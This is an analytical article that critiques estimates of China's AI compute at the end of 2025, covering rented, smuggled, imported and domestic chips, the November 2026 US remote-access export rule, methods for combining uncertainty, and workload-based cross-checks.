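**Rented compute = sum of the compute Chinese companies use at known projects × multiplier for undiscovered rentals**

The known projects include the ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, Tencent's and Alibaba's projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia. ChinaTalk uses tender documents and press reports to estimate a range for each. The range is narrow where someone has confirmed the number of GPUs, as with the Chinese company INF Tech, and wide for Johor. ChinaTalk then combines the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation.

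Johor matters mainly because of its size. The largest ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Southeast Asia could eventually reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or roughly 600,000 H100e, which is more than half of ChinaTalk's median estimate for the whole world. Tencent's December 2025 deal with a Japanese cloud provider is much smaller. The Carnegie Endowment puts it at $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100e. Thirty such deals would add up to about a million H100e. Misjudging Johor's size by a third would therefore cause a larger error than missing several contracts of Tencent's size.

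The multiplier is also drawn from a range, but ChinaTalk's article doesn't give its value. As a rough guess, if ChinaTalk's known projects added up to the same amount as King's tally of reported rentals, about 670,000 H100e, its median would imply a multiplier of about 1.5, meaning that a third of all rented compute was missing from the known projects. Garcia Herrero's figures suggest that a multiplier much above 2 would be too high for Southeast Asia, since counting every unknown tenant as Chinese only doubles the Chinese share. The figures don't cover the rest of the world, where small cloud companies are the largest gap in what is known. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers pressing such companies for compute, but not how many of the companies agreed.

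### Working down from the world's stock

King's analysis, published in May 2026, instead starts with all the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 and removes those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Without the compute that US frontier labs use | 11 million |
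| After sorting through the remaining, unnamed buyers | 9 million |

For the frontier labs, King counts data centers that came online as late as May 2026, because chips take at least three to six months to test and put into service. That cutoff is reasonable for counting chips sold by the end of 2025.

The upper bound is about 9 million H100e, 13 times the lower bound of 670,000, which is the amount that reporters and researchers have linked to Chinese customers. The 9 million is all the compute that was available to rent, and most of it surely went to other customers. Chinese companies could be using all of it only if nobody else except the frontier labs rented AI chips. Epoch AI also notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their compute.

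King thinks that the true amount is probably close to the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. That seems too low, because reporters are most likely to hear about large clusters and famous tenants, so a list of reported rentals should miss many smaller ones. But some reports describe capacity that companies had ordered and not yet received, which would make even the lower bound too high for the end of 2025.

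King's lower bound is 7% of the rentable pool of 9 million. ChinaTalk's median is 11%, and its interval runs from 7 to 20%. A share of 11% is plausible, given how few chips Chinese companies can buy. A share of 25% would be surprising but not impossible, so the top of ChinaTalk's interval should probably be higher. Oddly, ChinaTalk's range is narrower for rented compute, where the top is three times the bottom, than for smuggled chips, where the top is seven times the bottom.

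A third estimate is lower. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented compute makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. If the other 77% is the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, the rented compute is about 540,000 H100e. Adding the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 to the domestic stock raises the rented figure to about 800,000. These conversions are rough because the think tank may define the total differently, but they give another reason to doubt that Chinese companies rent several million H100e abroad.

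### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use this compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Latency would be a serious problem for a training run split between Johor and Beijing, since the chips have to exchange results after every step. But a run within one site avoids this problem because its chips communicate over short cables, regardless of where the engineers are.

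The developer has to move data into the site and the finished model out, but both transfers take little time compared with a training run that lasts weeks. For example, a developer might train a model of 700 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At about four bytes per token, the training text is 60 terabytes and takes 13 hours to send. The model, at 16 bits per parameter, is 1.4 terabytes and takes 19 minutes.

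According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have already used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. Garcia Herrero expects that if China lost access to compute abroad, it would mainly lose training capacity.

A reader made the same objection in a comment on ChinaTalk's article and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger barrier. The data argument is more convincing than the latency argument, but it applies to only part of the work. A developer can train on public web text anywhere, but may have to keep Chinese users' conversations, and any training that depends on them, in China. The restrictions probably affect which jobs companies send abroad more than how many chips they rent.

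ChinaTalk's claim holds in one respect. The million H100e are spread over many sites in several countries, so no company could use them all for one model. But training Grok 4 took the equivalent of only about 100,000 H100s, which a single large cluster in Johor could provide.

### Whether to count rented chips as Chinese

Rented chips can be better than smuggled ones while the contract lasts. They include the newest hardware, come in large clusters, and have a manufacturer willing to repair them, whereas Nvidia would not service smuggled chips. An estimate of what AI models Chinese companies could train in 2026 should include rented chips.

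But the United States can cut off access, either by refusing to supply data centers that serve Chinese companies or by pressuring the countries that host them. An estimate of the compute China would have left in a confrontation with the United States should therefore exclude what it rents abroad, and the more Chinese developers rely on rented compute, the more leverage the United States has.

The percentage increase from renting depends on the estimate of China's home stock. King says that 1 million rented H100e would increase China's compute by at least 80%, which implies a home stock of no more than about 1.3 million. With ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which includes smuggled chips, the increase would be 57%.

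### The rule of November 2026

Quartz (2026) reports that since November 2023, exporters have needed a US license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, anywhere outside the United States. BIS (2026) confirmed this in guidance on May 31. The guidance did not require legitimate data centers to shut down, and Chinese companies could still legally rent compute from a company such as Oracle.

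The new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and requires a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

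Legally, this is a control on chips rather than cloud services. The exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will serve such customers. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would extend the export control law to remote access itself, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is low:

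- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s, or about three racks

Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings, because linked data centers count as one. To stay below it, Chinese companies would have to divide the 1.03 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate among roughly 1,350 unconnected sites. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers and later reassigns them to Chinese customers.

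The rule separately requires a license for chip sales to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Oracle could therefore buy chips for Johor without that license. It would need the rule's other license if it planned to rent ByteDance the equivalent of more than 758 H100s for training language models.

The rule is milder for existing rentals. Morrison Foerster, citing the relevant clause, says the 90-day deadline applies to data centers already providing significant compute to Chinese companies, whereas Johnson applies it to pending chip sales. These data centers have until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply, but one that has finished building has less to lose by keeping its Chinese tenants,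 at least until its chips are out of date.

The rule has so far affected financing more than existing clusters. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centers serving Chinese companies, faced delays or extra reviews. Nobody had reported a canceled deal. Malaysia's government has told its data centers to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, reports that Malaysian projects counting on Chinese demand are at risk.

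None of this changes an estimate for the end of 2025. For 2027, the most likely effect is that rented compute grows much more slowly or begins to shrink, rather than disappearing in February. The Institute for Progress estimates that it will rise from 23% of China's total to as much as 32% in 2027, but that now looks doubtful unless BIS approves many licenses. Washington could also soften the rule in a trade deal. Garcia Herrero points out that the rule's future depends on talks between Washington and Beijing before their trade truce ends on January 10.

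The exemption for recommender systems will make the count harder. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, and many of the chips that run them can also train language models. An outsider who sees a full data center in Johor after February won't know whether the tenant has a license, qualifies for the exemption or is breaking the rule.

The licensing process could eventually improve estimates, though. Operators must now investigate who owns their customers, and those that apply for licenses will have to tell BIS about their Chinese tenants. If Congress released a summary of these applications, as it did for the H200, analysts could replace part of the multiplier with an official count.

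## Adding up the sources and their uncertainty

ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented compute add up to about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 1.8 million was inside China. A separate article estimated nearly the same total from Chinese companies' workloads.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
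| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| **Inside China** | **1.82 million** | not published |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Including rented compute** | **2.84 million** | 1.8–4.8 million |

If we instead use Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for smuggled chips, the estimated stock inside China rises to 2.0 million and the total to 3.05 million. Epoch AI's figure is based on better evidence about the mix of chip models, so 2.0 million is probably the better estimate of what was inside China.

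Newer evidence doesn't settle which smuggling figure is more accurate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.5 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts of H100s would be 1.0 million H100e. If the chips provided as much compute per watt as OpenAI's mostly Blackwell data center in Abilene, Texas, the total would be 1.3 million.

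The 1.5 gigawatts includes chips that arrived in 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect shipments in 2026 in public trade statistics, enough to buy about 590,000 H100e at B200 rack prices. Subtracting those chips leaves between 430,000 and 700,000 H100e for the end of 2025, a range that includes both medians. The declared values also make it unlikely that the trade data mainly captures cheaper computers. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for laptops or most ordinary servers.

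### Combining the intervals

The low ends of ChinaTalk's four intervals add up to 1.75 million H100e and the high ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the published range for the total. Adding the ends is correct only if the errors are perfectly correlated, so that whenever smuggling is at the bottom of its range, the other three sources are too. Each source has a 5% chance of being below its interval. If the errors were independent, the chance of all four being that low would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

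Independent errors partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is root-sum-square:

**Error in the total = √(sum of the squared errors in the parts)**

The error in each part is the distance from its median to one end of its interval. In thousands of H100e, this gives:

- Downward: √(65² + 259² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 610
- Upward: √(110² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,200

The total would then be between 2.2 million and 4.0 million, a range about 40% narrower than the published one.

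The truth is probably between these two cases, because the estimates share some errors. The most important shared error is misjudging how much activity stays hidden. If secret deals are harder to find than analysts assume, the estimates for smuggling and renting are both too low. Both estimates also include many Blackwells, so an error in converting Blackwells to H100e moves them in the same direction.

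Other errors would raise the estimate of smuggled compute and lower the estimate of rented compute, or the reverse. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers may be in China, or they may be in Malaysia and rented to Chinese customers, which would mean less smuggling and more renting. A company that can rent enough compute also has less reason to buy smuggled chips. The estimate for Chinese-made chips depends mostly on Huawei's shipments, which have little to do with smuggling or renting.

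A modest positive correlation between the sources seems reasonable. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair would give a range of roughly 2.1 million to 4.4 million. The 0.3 is a guess, but any value from 0 to 0.5 leaves the total well within the published range.

### What a simulation adds

Root-sum-square works best for symmetrical errors, and the errors here are lopsided. Smuggled compute could be 893,000 H100e above its median estimate but only 259,000 below it. A Monte Carlo simulation can account for this by repeatedly drawing a value for each of the four sources from a lopsided distribution that matches the source's interval, then adding the four values. The middle 90% of these sums is the interval for the total.

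Drawing each source independently from a curve fitted to ChinaTalk's interval gives a median total of about 2.9 million H100e and an interval of about 2.3 million to 4.1 million. The median is higher than the sum of the four medians, 2.84 million, for the same reason that averaging skewed draws raised Epoch AI's smuggling median. Adding medians, like adding the ends of the intervals, is correct when all the errors move together. Here the difference is only 2 or 3%, but it would be larger for a sum of many skewed estimates.

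A simulation can also include shared errors by applying one random factor to several inputs. Epoch AI divided smuggling in 2025 into the periods before, during and after the H20 restrictions. Drawing the three periods independently made the year's total look too certain, since a high draw in one period tended to offset a low draw in another, so Epoch AI multiplied all three by the same random factor. In a year one standard deviation above the median, this factor raises sales in every period by about 65%. A national model could apply a similar factor for hidden activity to both smuggling and renting.

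### What the intervals mean

The intervals express the analysts' judgment, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which comes from random sampling and shrinks when pollsters ask more people. ChinaTalk's smuggling simulation draws 200,000 sets of values from ranges that the analyst chose, so drawing two million sets would smooth the curve but add no information about smuggling.

An interval covers only the errors that the modeler included. Epoch AI estimated that the American cloud company CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. A check based on the company's power capacity gave 734,000, which is only 6% lower but outside the interval. The simulation varied the number of chips Nvidia sold, the delay before installation and the power that Blackwell chips use, but it always assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chip models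 as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

ChinaTalk describes its total as more uncertain than its published interval suggests. It says it is confident that the total is correct "within an order of magnitude" and would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. Taken literally, this means a range from 280,000 to 28 million H100e. The low end is less than China's legal imports and the high end is more than the world's stock, so the published interval is a better guide.

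### Which inputs matter most

The last column shows how much narrower the root-sum-square range would be if analysts knew one source exactly.

| Source | Error downward (H100e) | Error upward (H100e) | Narrowing of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 426,000 | 774,000 | 25% |
| Smuggled chips | 259,000 | 893,000 | 25% |
| Chinese-made chips | 344,000 | 196,000 | 7% |
| Legal imports | 65,000 | 110,000 | less than 1% |

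Rented compute is probably the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of smuggling. The upper limit for smuggling is too high because ChinaTalk added the highest estimates for 2024 and 2025, while the upper limit for renting is probably too low. If smuggling in the two years were independent, its upward error would fall to about 690,000.

Smuggling is by far the largest source of uncertainty in a total that covers only chips inside China. Knowing the smuggled amount exactly would shrink the range by more than half. Chinese-made chips are the largest part of that total and legal imports are the best documented, but better data on either would narrow the range much less. At the low end of the range, however, Chinese-made chips are the largest source of error.

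### Double counting and failed chips

Analysts who estimate each source separately can count the same chip twice. Megaspeed's missing chips, which total 111,000 H100e, are the largest known risk of double counting. Analysts could count any that are still in Malaysia as both smuggled and rented.

The estimate of legal imports has a much smaller error. Epoch AI counts all H20s as Chinese for simplicity, although it reports that Nvidia sold about $500 million of them to a customer outside China. At $11,400 each, that is about 44,000 chips, or 6,600 H100e.

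An analyst who adds smuggled chips to China's total also has to subtract them from another owner's. Epoch AI assumes that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because the known cases mostly involve server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. If so, smuggling reduces the compute of small buyers outside China and barely affects the American total.

ChinaTalk's total also includes chips that have failed. If every chip lasted exactly three years, China would have lost its A100s and a few A800s by the end of 2025, or about 65,000 H100e. That is 3.5% of the compute inside China, while the same assumption would remove 1.4% of compute worldwide. If a tenth of the smuggled chips, which Nvidia won't repair, had also failed permanently, China would lose another 45,000 H100e. Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips arrived.

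### The US total and the ratio

The most direct estimate for the United States multiplies the world total by the American share. Epoch AI's customs-based share of 72% dates from October 2026 and implies about 68% at the end of 2025, which gives

20 million × 0.68 ≈ 13.6 million H100e.

An earlier Epoch AI estimate was that the United States held about 75% at the end of 2025, which would be 15 million. However, its share could not have fallen from 75% to 72% by mid-2026 while it received 78% of new compute. The 75% probably measures something else, such as ownership.

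Counting by owner gives a higher total. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's compute, or 14.2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that xAI owned about 550,000 and CoreWeave 852,000, including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. Together these seven companies owned 15.6 million H100e, or 78% of the world's compute. Including smaller American owners would raise the total further. Some of these chips are abroad, so 15.6 million is not an estimate of the compute located in the United States.

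For the total by location, an error of five percentage points in the US share changes the estimate by 1 million H100e. Including the chip designers missing from the world total could add as much as 10%. A reasonable range is therefore 12.5 million to 15.5 million H100e.

| | United States | China | Ratio | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 13.6 million | 1.8–2.0 million | about 7 to 1 | 5–10 |
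| By access | 14.6 million | 2.8 million | about 5 to 1 | 3–7 |

Most of the uncertainty in the ratio of US to Chinese compute by location comes from the estimate of China's total. Varying the US total across its range moves the ratio from about 6.5 to 8, while plausible values for China's total move it from 5 to 10.

The American figure by access is the 15.6 million H100e that the seven companies own minus the 1 million that Chinese companies rent. This assumes that Chinese companies rent only from those seven, which isn't quite true, since some rent from Malaysian or Japanese providers. ChinaTalk instead suggests that the United States has some access to everything China doesn't use, about 17 million H100e. That would make the ratio of American to Chinese compute 6 to 1, but the 17 million includes compute that European, Gulf and other Asian customers are using.

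When compute is counted by who has access to it, every chip that a Chinese company rents from an American owner adds to China's total and reduces the American one. If Chinese companies rented 1.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's interval, and nothing else changed, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from about 5 to less than 4.

Some errors affect both countries' totals and partly cancel in the ratio. Epoch AI points out that the intervals for two companies' Nvidia chips may overlap even when it is clear which company has more, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold. Similarly, an error in the rating of Blackwell chips would raise or lower both national totals, though it would affect the American total more because the United States has more of these chips.

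### Why published shares run from 5 to 15%

| China's share | Source and measure | Date | Smuggled chips | Rented chips | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | Excluded | Excluded | Huawei is the only Chinese designer |
| About 10% | Epoch AI, by location | October 2026 | Partly included | Excluded | Imports plus Chinese production |
| 12.5% | ChinaTalk, by access | End of 2025 | Included | Included | Huawei and nine other Chinese designers |
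| 15% | Pilz and colleagues, by location | March 2025 | Only in known clusters | Excluded | 10–20% of the world's compute |

ChinaTalk loosely rounds its total to about an eighth (12.5%) of the world's compute, but 2.8 million out of 20 million is 14%. Without rented compute, the share is 9%, close to the customs-based 10%. The 15% estimate leaves out rented compute, so its similarity to ChinaTalk's figure is a coincidence.

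The lowest figure excludes smuggled chips because Epoch AI puts them in a separate category, which readers of its ownership explorer have to switch on. Adding them should bring the 5% closer to 10%. The starting point is Epoch AI's median of 400,000 H100e for Nvidia chips that China bought officially since 2022, plus 710,000 for Huawei's:

- Official Nvidia chips and Huawei: 1.11 million, or 5.6% of the world total
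- With 660,000 smuggled: 1.77 million, or 8.9%
- With 204,000 from other Chinese designers: 1.97 million, or 9.9%

Smuggled chips account for about three quarters of the gap, and chips from the smaller Chinese designers account for nearly all the rest. The result is 8.8% with ChinaTalk's lower smuggling figure and ranges from 8% to 15% across Epoch AI's smuggling interval. Smuggling can therefore explain most of the gap, but the close match at 9.9% depends on using the median smuggling estimate.

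The match is also less exact than it looks because the dates differ. The United States received an unusually large share of new compute in early 2026, so China's share by location was probably above 10% at the end of 2025. If China's share of new compute fell in proportion to that of all other countries outside the United States, its share by location at the end of 2025 was about 11%, or 2.3 million H100e. That is 300,000 H100e more than the sum above, and more smuggling could explain the difference.

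It is also unclear how many smuggled chips the 10% includes. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China, because China records where goods were made. An estimate based on China's records would include many smuggled servers, while one based on the destinations declared in Taiwan's export records would count those servers toward countries such as Malaysia.

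King projects that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. This 5% is a share of the US total, not the world total. If the United States has about 70% of the world's compute, China's share of the world total would be less than 3.5%.

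## Checking the total against workloads and official figures

The demand-side method checks chip counts by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services and training runs use, then calculating how many chips that would take. A separate ChinaTalk article used this method and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly ChinaTalk's supply-side total for chips in China and rented abroad. The two writers did not share their numbers with each other until both had finished.

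| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference running at any moment | Sum of workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million chip-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | 431,000 + 128,000 | about 558,000 |
| Whole fleet | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The first figure is a sum of guesses about individual workloads. The largest is 50,000 H100e for business use of AI models. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organizations each used over 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used over 10 billion, for a total of at least 290 trillion. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so these customers would need about 41,000 H100e running continuously. It then adds a rough allowance for other American providers and sets Chinese business use at 40% of the US total.

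ChinaTalk allocates 30,000 H100e to recommendation systems and 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial uses, the figure it trusts least. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and outsiders don't know how much of their video is processed on data center chips.

### Two utilization rates

"Utilization" here means the share of chips in use, rather than the share of peak speed they reach. The 55% figure covers chips already serving users, which are partly idle at night and have some capacity left free for busy periods. The 20% figure covers every chip China has bought, including those in transit, in half-finished clusters or in reserve.

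The last step divides the result by 20%, which multiplies it by five, so that percentage affects the total more than any workload does. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. ChinaTalk bases the 20% figure on conversations and on the range others commonly suggest, not on measurements.

ChinaTalk's estimate also seems to count some idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of the fleet doing any work at a given moment. By its own figures, the working chips are 237,000 H100e for inference plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training, or about 271,000 in total. Dividing that by 20% gives a fleet of about 1.4 million H100e. ChinaTalk instead divides 558,000, which already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs, and gets 2.8 million. In a fleet that large, just under 10% of the chips would be working at any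 moment, slightly below the bottom of ChinaTalk's own range.

Installation delays can't explain so many idle chips. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that 60 to 80% of the AI compute sold worldwide was running at the end of that year. If China had installed the same share of its chips, the minimum of 558,000 would imply a fleet of only 700,000 to 930,000. A fleet of 1.8 million or more would require many idle data centers or a lot of work that ChinaTalk missed.

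Some data centers are probably idle. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* ("Research report on putting AI computing infrastructure to use", 2025), by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, finds that the load on AI data centers varies widely and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned companies.

China's official utilization rate of 71.4% doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it apparently measures the share of racks that are occupied, even by idle chips, in computing facilities of all kinds. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) describes it as the utilization rate of the country's computing facilities, but CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), covering the same press conference, calls it the rack utilization rate.

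### How much the match proves

The supply-side interval runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e and the demand-side range from 1.9 to 5.6 million. Nearly any plausible chip count would have fallen within the demand-side range, so the test was easy to pass. The match is so close mostly by luck. If both ranges were 90% intervals, two sound and independent methods would agree within 2% only about 3% of the time. ChinaTalk says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

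The two counts also treat rented compute differently. The supply-side count adds 1.03 million H100e rented abroad. The demand-side count starts from everything Chinese companies run, in China or abroad, but then scales up to all the chips China has purchased, a total that excludes rented chips. If its 2.8 million covers only purchased chips, it should be compared with the 1.8 million inside China, which would make the demand-side estimate about 50% too high.

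The 1.03 million rented H100e could do all the work in ChinaTalk's estimate by running only 26% of the time, without any chips in China. Companies don't usually rent expensive hardware and leave it idle, so either Chinese companies rented much less than that or they run far more work than ChinaTalk found.

### A check against token counts

Official statistics on tokens suggest that the workload estimate contains two large errors. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e, 237,000 H100e would process about 4.6 trillion tokens a day. But China's daily use had reached 100 trillion tokens by the end of 2025, according to the head of the National Data Administration, quoted by the Fujian government (2026). Processing that many at the same rate would take 5.2 million H100e running around the clock, more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all the compute Chinese companies own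 or rent.

Real services can process tokens much faster than ChinaTalk assumes. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces DeepSeek's own figures for 24 hours in February 2025. The company processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens on an average of 1,814 H800s, or 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, which is 22 times ChinaTalk's rate. At DeepSeek's rate, 100 trillion tokens a day would need about 234,000 H100e, almost the same as ChinaTalk's 237,000.

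So ChinaTalk seems to have assumed about 22 times too few tokens and chips about 22 times too slow. The corrected figure is probably still too low, because DeepSeek read more than half of its input from a cache, which saved most of the work of processing that input, and few operators are likely to be as efficient. At half DeepSeek's speed, processing the tokens would take about 470,000 H100e. This excludes recommendation and surveillance systems, whose work may not appear in token statistics.

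The official token counts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Officials describe exponential growth from just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end. At a steady exponential rate, that would add up to about 8,000 trillion tokens for the year, but Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* ("China produced over 27% of the world's data in 2025"), reports an official total of 21,100 trillion. Growth may have come mostly early in the year, or the daily and annual figures may cover different services.

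Daily use then rose to 140 trillion by March 2026, growing almost fourfold a year. ChinaTalk projects that fivefold growth in inference during 2026 would bring the fleet to 11 million H100e, assuming 80% of the fleet stays outside the minimum installed base. The minimum would rise only to 2.3 million H100e. ChinaTalk thinks China's fleet was already larger than that, so companies could meet most of the new demand with idle chips, if those chips exist.

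### From training runs to a pool of chips

Training needs a different calculation because it comes in bursts. ChinaTalk estimates how many chip-hours all Chinese training takes in a year and divides by the hours that one chip spends on it:

**Training pool = chip-hours of training per year ÷ training hours per chip per year**

ChinaTalk starts from DeepSeek's V3 model, which took 2.788 million H800-hours to train. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so training would have taken 57 days with all of them running. ChinaTalk multiplies the hours by 1.5, to 4.2 million, because it suspects that Chinese developers understate their compute. It then estimates the yearly training of five large companies, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-linked organizations, and adds video models, image models and simulations for self-driving cars. The total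 is 298 million H100e-hours, about 71 times the adjusted V3 figure.

ChinaTalk assumes that each training chip is in use for four months a year, and 80% of the time during those months:

- 8,760 hours × 4/12 × 80% = 2,336 hours per chip
- 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

If the chips trained for eight months a year, half as many would be enough, and the final estimate would fall by about 320,000 H100e. ChinaTalk says training chips may switch to inference between runs. Any chips that do are already counted in the inference pool, so adding the two pools counts them twice.

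The number of chip-hours is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final run. An estimate that starts from a published training run therefore depends heavily on how much it adds for experiments. ChinaTalk's estimate includes an allowance for them, but the size of that allowance is a guess.

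V3 may also be a poor guide to newer models because its run was almost entirely pretraining, the first and usually longest stage. Epoch AI assumes that developers reach 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and learns from the results. A model that relies more on reinforcement learning therefore takes more chip-hours for the same number of operations.

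### How companies divide their chips

OpenAI is the best documented American case. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, with the research amount spread over several years. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

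OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Half of that is nearly seven times ChinaTalk's training pool of 128,000 for the whole of China. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, but the comparison still makes ChinaTalk's figure look low.

A simple split between training and inference would leave out much of what Google's and Meta's chips do. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers use it for both training and inference. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that recommendation systems used roughly half of Meta's compute in mid-2025.

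Chinese sources contradict each other on how demand divides between training and inference. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) ("Research report on intelligent computing services") states that training large models accounts for over 70% of current demand and that inference will take over 70% in the future. A footnote to the same sentence cites an IDC forecast that inference would reach 72.6% in 2025. By June 2026, IDC expected inference to pass 70% by 2027, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese engineering research center 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

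The official survey that Liu reports found that Chinese organizations used 101 exabytes of data for inference in 2025 and 98 for training, the first time inference had used more. But an exabyte of video and an exabyte of text take very different amounts of computing, so these figures don't show how the organizations divided their chips between inference and training.

### Moving chips between training and inference

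Even an accurate split would soon be out of date, because operators can change it quickly. DeepSeek runs inference on all its servers when demand is high and moves some to research and training each night. During the 24 hours it reported, inference used 278 servers at the peak and about 227 on average, which freed about 400 chips on average for other work. A company preparing a new model could move many more within days if it accepted slower service or fewer users.

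The type of chip limits how much an operator can gain by moving chips from inference to training. The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed and is much better suited to inference than to training. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group reports 5,700 output tokens per second from each H20 server, or about 710 per chip if a server holds the usual eight. That is 38% of the 1,850 that DeepSeek averaged per H800, although the conditions differed. An operator that moved H20s to training would lose a lot of inference capacity and gain very little training capacity.

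ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to train on their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. Its supply-side count puts H800s and all smuggled chips at about 570,000 H100e combined, more than four times its training pool. That is enough to fill the pool, but only chips in big, well-connected clusters can work together on a leading model.

CAICT's 2025 report says that pretraining a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. By the official count, China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. A small center with a few hundred petaflops, equal to a few hundred H100s at 16-bit precision, can run finished models or train much smaller ones. Smaller centers will mostly keep using their chips for inference and fine-tuning.

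### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes a figure for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing capacity. The National Data Administration's annual report puts it at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025 and specifies 16-bit precision, according to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* ("Report: China's AI computing capacity ranks second in the world"). One PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second, and an H100 performs about 0.99 quadrillion at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits:

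- At 16 bits: 1.59 million ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100e
- At 8 bits: 1.59 million ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.8 million H100e

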